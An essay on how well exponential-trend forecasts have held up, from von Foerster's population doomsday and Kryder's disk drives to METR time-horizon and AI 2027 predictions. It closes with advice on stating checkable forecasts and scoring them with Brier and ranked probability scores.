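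In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, explains why population growth does not keep accelerating. Population grew so fast mainly because fewer children died. Once child mortality is low, it can't fall much further, so it stops speeding up growth. Meanwhile, people came to want smaller families, and in surveys almost everywhere they now say they want about two children.

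Biological limits would have kept the population from following the formula indefinitely in any case. Critics pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, and the formula's doubling time falls below nine months in May 2025. If we assume a more realistic limit of, say, 4% growth a year, the formula becomes impossible in 2002. A forecaster in 1960 could have worked out this deadline for a slowdown without knowing anything about later birth rates, though not the date the slowdown would actually come.

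Ediev thinks the model may have captured a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, better technology keeps more people alive, and population grows further. If so, the model's date was wrong even though it identified the cause correctly. This matters for arguments about AI that improves AI, because showing that a feedback exists doesn't show how long it will dominate. Similarly, Birchenall allows that current rates of progress in AI may be real and have large consequences, but says they need not lead to endlessly accelerating growth.

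He is just as wary of extrapolating decline. As a joke, he extends Japan's natural population loss of 0.77% a year to the whole world and announces an empty planet on 5 May 3108. (A steady loss of 0.77% would still leave about two million people alive on that date, so the joke must rest on some further assumption.)

Using World Bank data up to 2023, Yakovenko forecasts that the world population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite that year. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Popular Science already puts the population at around 8.3 billion, above Yakovenko's maximum, but he says his fit does not necessarily apply to the UN's slightly higher figures. Anyone checking his forecast in 2030 will therefore need to use the World Bank series.

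Whether von Foerster's forecast failed is debatable. He and his colleagues made it on the condition that growth continued as before, and argued that people should prevent this by roughly halving the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. MacEachern therefore says that the world began to do what they had recommended, though this doesn't show that their paper had much influence. The conditional forecast was never tested in its last three decades, because the condition no longer held. Readers who took it as a prediction of the population in 2026 were wrong by an unlimited factor, since the forecast for that year was infinite.

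### Kryder's disk drive for 2020

Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk-drive maker Seagate, also made a conditional forecast. In the 2009 paper *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?*, he and Chang Soo Kim asked whether any new kind of memory could replace the hard disk by 2020. For comparison, they projected what a disk would be like by then, assuming that storage density would keep growing by about 40% a year. On that assumption, a 2.5-inch drive with two platters (the spinning discs that hold the data) would store well over ten terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40.

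This forecast is close to ideal for checking because it gives a measure, a growth rate, a date and the format of the product. In 2009 a drive of that format held roughly half a terabyte. At 40% growth a year, capacity doubles every 2.1 years and increases 40-fold in 11 years, so the drive would have held about 20 terabytes by 2020.

In 2020 a two-platter drive of that size held two terabytes and cost more than $40. Capacity had grown fourfold, at 13% a year, doubling every five and a half years. At that pace it would reach 20 terabytes in about 2038.

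The large drives used in data centres improved at a similar rate, so the slow growth in small drives probably wasn't just due to manufacturers losing interest as flash memory replaced them in laptops. The biggest drives held about two terabytes on four platters in 2009 and 18 terabytes on nine platters in 2020, which is again a fourfold increase per platter. Much of the growth in total capacity came from fitting more platters into the case, which can't go on for long.

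The measure and the baseline were fine, and the growth rate described the recent past reasonably well, but it then fell to about a third of its former value. The industry knew that the trend could not continue without a new technology, because heat makes the magnetic grains that store data lose their magnetisation as engineers shrink them. It planned to make drives that briefly heat the disk with a laser while writing, which allows a more stable material, but these did not reach the market in large numbers until well after the forecast's date. Kurzweil's account of successive S-curves does not include such a delay, though here it accounts for most of a tenfold error.

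### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

By contrast, official projections of solar power were too low. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts by 2030, but capacity passed that level in 2016.

Growing from 23 to 244 gigawatts takes 3.4 doublings, or one every 6.2 years over 21 years. But solar capacity had been doubling about every two years since 2000, so the projection assumed that growth would drop to a third of its earlier rate almost immediately. A forecaster who extended the two-year doubling time would have correctly predicted 244 gigawatts around the end of 2016.

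The agency repeated the assumption in later editions of its outlook. Each edition started from a higher baseline, because more panels had gone up, but still showed yearly installations levelling off or growing slowly. Critics plotted the forecasts on one chart, where they appeared as nearly flat lines beneath the steep curve of actual installations.

The agency defends its scenarios by saying they show where existing policies lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair description of the method, and governments did keep adopting new policies, but it doesn't help anyone who used the figures to plan a power grid. Governments also adopted those policies partly because costs were falling, which the trend already reflected.

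Still, the slowdown did come, only later and more gently. Suppose that both lines start at 23 gigawatts at the end of 2009 and run to the end of 2024, when the world had just under 1,900 gigawatts:

| Assumption | Capacity at the end of 2024 | Compared with the actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 6.2 years (the 2009 projection as a steady path) | about 120 gigawatts | 15 times too low |
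| Doubling every 2 years | about 4,200 gigawatts | 2.2 times too high |

Extrapolation was clearly the better method here, but its assumption of a constant rate failed too, because the doubling time lengthened to about three years after 2016. After fifteen years, the simple extrapolation was off by a little over one doubling, which made its date about two years too early. Kryder's forecast was off by more than three doublings after eleven years. Both technologies had grown steadily for a long time when the forecasters wrote, and they could not have told from the shape of either curve which one was about to slow sharply.

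### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil made many more forecasts that can be checked, and their scores differ widely. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86%, and 3 wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent assessment of the predictions for 2009 in 2013. He divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the 531 ratings, 43% were "true" or "weakly true", 43% were "false" or "weakly false", and in the remaining 14% the volunteer could not decide. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the predictions for 2019, with more volunteers. A little over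 half the ratings were "false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true".

Much of the gap between 86% and 43% comes from how scorers interpret the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. The fastest supercomputer that year reached less than a tenth of that speed on the standard test. When a journalist raised this, Kurzweil replied that Google's network of machines could count as a supercomputer. In the ordinary sense of "supercomputer", the prediction was wrong in 2009 and came true about three years later, which is a small error for a ten-year forecast. Scoring predictions only as "correct" or "wrong" hides the size of such errors.

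A percentage of correct predictions is also little evidence of skill unless one knows how hard the predictions were. Predicting in 1999 that people would use portable computers in 2009 carried almost no risk. Being right 43% of the time is impressive if the predictions were all bold, but poor if half of them were safe. Armstrong's volunteers did not compare Kurzweil with another forecaster who had answered the same questions, so their scores can't show how skilled he was.

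His forecast for computing power is easier to judge because it uses a number. *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. A graphics card that cost $700 in 2020 performed about 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, or 4 × 10^13 per $1,000. That falls short by a factor of more than 200, or nearly eight doublings. Counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 60, or six doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace the forecast required, the trend was six to eight years behind. Computing actually became cheaper more slowly than that, so reaching the threshold would take considerably longer.

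The predicted growth rate was therefore wrong, which counts against the law of accelerating returns, because Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Yet AI programs that converse fluently arrived before his date of 2029. Companies made up for expensive computing by spending far more than $1,000 on it. A forecaster can be far off on the amount of computing and still be nearly right about the capability, or be right about the amount when the capability has not arrived.

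### Schrittwieser's dates for 2026

In a September 2025 essay, Julian Schrittwieser predicted from METR's chart that models would complete an eight-hour working day of tasks by the middle of 2026.

The prediction came true several months early on that chart because growth had sped up, although the forecaster had been accused of naive optimism. The February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 left some doubt on its own, because its confidence interval started at 5 hours, but by May METR had added Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours.

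The threshold is more open to dispute. The 12- and 16-hour figures are horizons at 50% success. At 80%, Ramez Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of four hours. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the company's figures for October 2026 imply a 50% horizon of just over two hours. The prediction is correct if "a full working day" means a horizon on METR's tasks, but wrong if it means that an employer could expect to hand over a day's work in July and get it back finished that evening. The second reading is more useful for hiring decisions, but the first is fairer for judging Schrittwieser as a forecaster because his argument was about METR's trend.

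His other prediction was that some model would match human experts across many industries by 31 December 2026. On GDPval, the test he relied on, the best model at the time won or tied about 48% of the comparisons with professionals. In December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. If matching experts means winning or tying half the time, the prediction came true a year before its deadline.

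But the forecast predicted little, because the best model was already within about two points of that threshold. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model slightly worse than the professionals can still score above 50%. GDPval also gives the model complete instructions and all the files it needs for a single piece of work, whereas experts spend much of their time finding out what the task is. In METR's November tests, models failed to design any useful evaluation of AI, which is at least a reason to doubt that matching experts on GDPval means matching them at their jobs. The scores rose faster than Schrittwieser needed, so the premise in doubt is that reaching the threshold demonstrates the capability.

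### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

AI 2027 describes events month by month, so AI Futures Project can check its own scenario before the main event is due. It compares real progress with the scenario's and gives the result as a percentage. For the 2025 predictions, it first found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later estimate was about 75%, and after that it gave a range of 70 to 90%.

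If a measure took ten months to reach the level the scenario predicted after six and a half, progress on that measure ran at 65% of the predicted pace. This kind of percentage is useful because it expresses the error in units a forecaster cares about and gives partial credit for being nearly right. Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast would have scored about 75% on this method, since the machine took 13 years instead of ten.

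It also translates into dates. The scenario, published in April 2025, has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. If the whole story runs at a constant fraction of its predicted speed, the date moves as follows:

| Pace compared with the scenario | Months from April 2025 | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 70% | 33 | late December 2027 |
| 75% | 31 | late October 2027 |
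| 90% | 26 | May 2027 |

The table assumes that real progress follows the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. AI 2027 predicts accelerating progress, so most of the progress comes near the end. Suppose the scenario's doubling time is four months at first and two months later, while the real one stays at five. Real progress then runs at 80% of the predicted pace in the first period and 40% in the second, although the real growth rate hasn't changed. A good grade for 2025 shows that the scenario's slow early part was roughly right, but it can't show that explosive growth will follow, because a forecast of steady exponential growth could have received a similar grade over the same months.

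For the same reason, a rising grade is more informative than a high one. An average over the whole period also responds slowly to recent change. If progress ran at 65% for the first nine months and the average after 15 months is 75%, the last six months must have run at 90%. These durations are invented, and the grades may have risen partly because the authors added measures or got better data. But a real rise would mean that progress was catching up with an accelerating schedule, as someone who believes in the feedback would expect.

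The grade also depends on arithmetic choices. Suppose the scenario has a measure growing fourfold in a year, which is two doublings, and it actually grows 2.5-fold, which is 1.3 doublings. Counted in doublings, growth was 66% of the predicted pace. Counted in plain units, it was 50%, because the measure gained 1.5 times its starting value instead of 3 times. Averaging over several measures adds another choice, since one at 30% and one at 100% also average 65%, and the slow one may be the one that matters. Finally, the authors are grading their own forecast. They went further than Kurzweil by choosing a method that could show they were wrong and publishing a first grade well below 100%, but an outsider with the same data could reasonably give a different number.

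### The forecasts that people remember

These cases are poor evidence of how often extrapolation works, because forecasts with striking claims or outcomes are more likely to be remembered. People remember von Foerster's paper because it named a Friday the 13th and an infinite population. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes a conference that researchers held in Vienna to mark the day. A less striking paper from 1960 that projected the population of 2000 to within 5% would not have prompted a conference. Kryder's projection is well known because disk makers missed it by a wide margin, and critics of the International Energy Agency collected its solar projections because they were all wrong in the same direction. Schrittwieser's essay is recent and had many readers, but a different essay might be the famous one if his dates had been wrong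 by years.

A long and accurate list of failed forecasts can still be selected to favour either side. Sceptics collect predictions of disaster that didn't come true, and enthusiasts collect experts who wrongly said a trend would stop. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts on 53 technologies avoid much of this problem because nobody chose those forecasts for being memorable.

Vague forecasts cause a further bias, because nobody can score a claim that AI will be "transformative" within a few years, or that a technology will "soon" hit a wall, so these claims are never recorded as failures. Forecasters who gave a number, such as Kryder, have visible errors, and someone who compares track records will tend to think worse of them than of people whose claims were too vague to be proved false.

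## How to state a forecast so that it can be checked

Before the measurements come in, forecasters can avoid vague claims by settling everything that people might later dispute. *Position*, the conference version of the paper by Ge and colleagues, calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Much of that rigour means stating what forecasters usually leave the reader to guess.

### What to write down

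A forecast that extends an exponential trend needs nine pieces of information.

1. Name the measure and its version. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and METR's other estimates for the same model are 94 and 78. The Epoch Capabilities Index has specialised versions too. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. By the rule of five points per doubling, the last two are more than a doubling apart.

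2. Say which systems count. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, so a forecast that counts them should give an earlier date. The choice also affects how past forecasts look. thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Next to METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, unreleased models included, that looks like a clear miss, but METR's figure for all developers together was 1.4.

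3. Give the baseline with its date and interval. Without the interval, a later reader can't tell a wrong growth rate from a noisy starting value.

4. Give the doubling time and the period of the data behind it, so that a reader who recalculates the rate later can use the same period.

5. State the form of the curve. "Doubling every four months" could mean a constant pace or today's pace on a curve that is speeding up. Ge and colleagues compared five curves fitted to the same 15 models, so the data do not make this choice for the forecaster.

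6. State the threshold and the reason for it. METR's 2025 forecast, as Ge and colleagues quote it, was that within five years AI would be capable of "automating many software tasks that currently take humans a month". "Many" could mean a fifth of such tasks or nearly all of them. The reason lets readers see whether the threshold still serves its purpose once a system reaches it.

7. List the conditions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. The company's chief executive, meanwhile, had called for a slower pace. A forecaster may reasonably exclude a deliberate halt to training, but the condition has to be an event that people can observe separately from the measure. A forecast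 that applies only "if the trend continues" can't fail.

8. Name the source that settles the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% for the same model on the same day with the standard software it uses to compare developers, and 99.9% with software that includes features OpenAI designed. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would be right or wrong depending on the source.

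9. Say what happens if the source changes or the test reaches its ceiling. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR explains that some of the others were no longer publicly available, so a forecaster may be unable to get a new value for the baseline model. Small revisions matter too. Epoch AI has published both 166 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, and a forecast with a threshold of 167 needs a rule about which figure counts.

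A forecast about AI companies' internal systems is particularly hard to settle because the companies decide what to publish. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI labs to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Without such a law, a forecast that counts internal models may never be settled.

### A vague claim rewritten

The claim "AI doubles every few months, so it will do a month's work by 2027" lacks a measure, a baseline and a success rate, and its date is unclear. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and those deadlines are three doublings apart if the doubling time is four months.

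Here is a version that a forecaster could have written at the start of April 2026:

> The measure is METR's 50% time horizon, version 1.1, for publicly available models. The baseline is Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours on 5 February 2026 (interval 5 to 66 hours). The main assumption is a constant doubling time of 122 days, which lies between METR's estimates for models since 2024 (89 days) and since 2023 (131 days). The threshold is 167 hours, one working month, because managers can divide many larger projects into pieces of about that size. The forecast is void if a law or an agreement between companies stops the leading developers from training new models for more than three months. The forecast resolves according to METR's time-horizon page. A model counts from its public release, and METR has 90 days after each deadline to publish a value. If METR replaces version 1.1, the first value it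 publishes under the new version counts. If METR gives only a lower bound, the model counts once that bound reaches 167 hours. If METR has no usable value for any leading model from the six months before a deadline, that deadline stays unresolved.

The 90 days are included because METR warns on that page that it may take some time to measure a new model and may skip some releases. The rule about replacement matters because Timothy Lee had already written on 2 April that the chart "might be obsolete soon".

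The forecast also needs probabilities. The second column below uses Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula with a seven-year record, the lower of the two volatilities estimated earlier for AI (0.9), and the uncertainty in the baseline. The third column repeats the calculation with a doubling time of 244 days, in case growth slows to half its pace. The final forecast gives the second column three-quarters of the weight and the third a quarter.

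| A released model reaches 167 hours by | Doubling every 122 days | Doubling every 244 days | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 25% | 6% | 20% |
| 30 June 2027 | 58% | 19% | 48% |
| 31 December 2027 | 80% | 33% | 68% |
| 31 December 2028 | 96% | 58% | 86% |

The weights are a judgement, and another forecaster might reasonably choose others. But anyone who disagrees can now say whether they dispute the volatility, the baseline or the chance of a slowdown. The two readings of "by 2027" are also now separate forecasts, with probabilities of 20% and 68%. The remaining 14% covers every date after 2028 and the possibility that no model ever gets there.

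### Checkpoints before the crossing date

A checkpoint is a forecast of the value that the measure will have on some date before the crossing date. It lets people find out within months whether a forecast is on course. The worked case has a natural checkpoint on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, 210 days after the baseline. Starting from 12 hours, the doubling times give these predictions:

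| Doubling time | Doublings in 210 days | Predicted horizon on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.4 | 62 hours |
| 122 days | 1.7 | 40 hours |
| 207 days | 1.0 | 24 hours |

METR published its update 11 weeks after the release. Faisal's second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours or one working week, matches the prediction for 122 days.

This isn't enough for a verdict, for two reasons. The first is that the estimate is noisy. A 40-hour estimate would rule out 62 hours only if the top of its interval were less than 1.55 times the estimate. Even METR's improved interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended further than that, and an interval proportionally as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 would run from 17 to 220 hours and contain all three predictions. Kinniment and colleagues state in the title of the update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so assuming a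 much narrower interval would be optimistic.

The second reason is that the task suite changed. The 12-hour figure comes from version 1.1, and the working-week figure comes from a suite with much longer tasks. Suppose the new suite changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 1.5, about as much as the January revision changed GPT-5's. If the horizon rose to 18 hours, growth to 40 hours in 210 days would mean a doubling time of 182 days. If it fell to 8 hours, the doubling time would be 90 days. The same reading for GPT-6 Astra could therefore support either the fast trend or something close to the slow one.

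METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months is better evidence than this single comparison, because it comes from more than two models. It implies a horizon of 45 hours for the checkpoint. Naam also reports a chart by Benjamin Todd that puts the most powerful models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's capability index into hours, so his figure depends on the old relation between the index and the horizon still holding. This evidence favours a doubling time near four months but doesn't rule out the other two.

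A forecaster can work out in advance how late a checkpoint must be to tell two growth rates apart. Predictions based on doubling times of 89 and 122 days differ by 0.64 doublings after 210 days, and by two doublings, a factor of four, only after 658 days. The crossing date comes after 463 days, so if readings could be wrong by a factor of four, no earlier checkpoint could reliably separate the two predictions. Predictions based on doubling times of 89 and 207 days differ by two doublings after 312 days, in mid-December 2026. A checkpoint that month can tell the fastest trend from the slowest, but probably can't do more.

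Wide intervals matter less when a result is far from the forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* checks a forecast about models that answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning. An earlier study by the same group, *Think Fast*, had used data up to April 2026 to predict that the 50% horizon of such models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model came close to the ceiling of the test. Even the bottom of the range is above 7 minutes, so the median forecast was too slow by more than a year. The group's other forecast, 30 minutes by the end of the decade, falls inside the range and remains open.

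With two checkpoints, a forecaster can also begin to tell whether the baseline or the growth rate was wrong, since a single reading above the forecast fits either explanation. If METR's reading is one doubling above the forecast at both checkpoints, the growth rate was right and the baseline was probably too low. If the gap grows from one doubling to two, the growth rate was too low.

### Questions that forecasters have answered

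The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts about time horizons in April and May 2026. The longest measured horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings above the baseline of 1.5 hours. Eight months remained from the beginning of May, so the forecast implies one doubling every seven months, which is METR's trend for 2019–2025. With a doubling every four months, the forecast would be six hours.

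On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and the model nearly reached the experts' figure for December. Naam rounds its value to four hours, which would be above the experts' 3.4, so the question must use METR's exact number. METR had tested an early version of the model in March, so part of the growth the experts were predicting had already happened when they answered. The timing was partly bad luck, but there is always a gap between the models that exist and those that have been released, and forecasters can allow for it.

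The question was good because it stated the success rate, the baseline and the date, so anyone can convert the answer into a doubling time and see which trend the median expert relied on. The result is evidence against that trend, but one median that was too low in one year doesn't show that the experts forecast badly in general.

METR also polled its own staff about future horizons, asking them to assume that METR would report a comparable number. This condition was reasonable because the staff knew that models were outgrowing the tasks. But METR is more likely to lack a usable number if models improve quickly, so the condition tends to limit the forecast to cases with slower progress.

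Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast and slow growth are equally likely. Fast growth leads to a horizon of 100 hours, and METR then has a 40% chance of being able to report a comparable value. Slow growth leads to a horizon of 30 hours, with a 90% chance of a report. If METR does report a value, the chance that growth was slow rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or 69%. A staff member who forecasts the horizon on the condition that METR reports it will therefore give a lower number than one who forecasts it without that condition. Readers who overlook the condition will think METR's staff expect slower progress than they do.

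People could also disagree about what counts as "comparable", since some may see METR's new November suite as a continuation of the old measure and others as a replacement. The poll would be easier to interpret if it also included questions about how likely METR is to publish a number and what the horizon would be if it did not.

Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast thousands of questions, takes another approach. It has no single measure of general AI, so it uses a list of tests that one system must pass. For its question on "weakly general" AI, the system has to

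- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
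- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

A more demanding question, on the first "general AI system", requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, assemble a detailed model car, and score highly on questions from many academic fields and on programming problems.

These criteria are far easier to check than "human-level AI", and requiring one system to meet them all stops people from combining the best results of several systems. But the tests used to settle a forecast can become unusable or unreliable over time. The Loebner Prize has not taken place since 2019, and outsiders can't tell how many SAT papers were in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. Companies also don't have to run the tests. A laboratory with a capable system may see no reason to make it play a game from 1984,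 so the recorded date could be later than when the system was first able to pass.

The last test to be passed also determines the date. For the harder question, AI could meet the academic and programming requirements years before it can do the robotic assembly, and the question would stay unresolved until then. Its date is therefore not a suitable forecast of when AI will automate office work, which doesn't require building a model car.

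### Scoring the forecasts

Once a question has an answer, forecasters need a way to grade a probability. The most common is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave 50% scores 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the first scores 0.64 and the second still scores 0.25.

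Because the score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 100% to sound bold raises the expected score to 0.30, and stating 50% to sound cautious raises it to 0.25. If the score used the absolute difference instead of its square, stating 100% would give the best expected score.

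A forecast of a crossing date is a probability distribution, so it gives a probability for every deadline. The ranked probability score is the average of the Brier scores for each deadline. The table shows this score for the rewritten forecast and three others. The second row uses the same method as the 122-day column of the earlier table, but with METR's old doubling time. The third is a single date in mid-May 2027, stated as a certainty, and the fourth is an invented sceptic's forecast.

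| Forecast | End of 2026 | June 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Score if the crossing comes in September 2027 | Score if there is none by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten forecast | 20% | 48% | 68% | 86% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 9% | 24% | 42% | 68% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Mid-May 2027 for certain | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sceptic | 2% | 5% | 8% | 15% | 0.39 | 0.01 |

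If a model crosses the threshold in September 2027, the single-date forecast is only four months off but scores much worse than the rewritten forecast, because it was stated as certain. If no model crosses by the end of 2028, the sceptic's forecast scores best by a wide margin.

The four deadlines are a rough selection, and three of them fall within one year. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this problem by adding up the squared errors over every possible deadline, which gives a length of time. For a forecast that names a single date, the score is the absolute error, which is four months in this example. For a spread of dates, it is the average distance between the forecast dates and the actual date, minus half the average distance between two dates drawn at random from the forecast.

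Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to May 2027, September 2027 and January 2028, and the crossing comes in September 2027. The forecast dates are on average 2.7 months from the actual date. Two dates drawn independently from the forecast are on average 3.6 months apart, and half of that is 1.8. The score is the difference between 2.7 and 1.8, or about 0.9 months. The same method works for a checkpoint, but errors are better measured in doublings than in hours. In hours, an overestimate by a factor of two counts as a larger error than an underestimate by the same factor.

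The logarithmic score is a stricter alternative, since it depends only on the probability that a forecaster gave to the period in which the event occurred. Here that period is the second half of 2027, to which the rewritten forecast gives 20% and the sceptic gives 3%. The forecaster who was certain of mid-May gives it 0% and so receives an infinite penalty, despite being wrong by only four months. For crossing dates, the continuous ranked probability score is usually better because a forecast scores better the closer it is to the actual date.

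These scores are weak evidence after a single crossing, because the four deadlines in the table all depend on that event and so amount to little more than one test. Anyone who thinks the recent pace is a better guide than the old one should publish forecasts for many measures and compare their average score with that of a simple rule, such as extending the 2019–2025 trend. In the table, the rewritten forecast scores better than that rule (0.10 against 0.13) if the crossing comes in September 2027, but worse (0.37 against 0.18) if no model crosses by the end of 2028.
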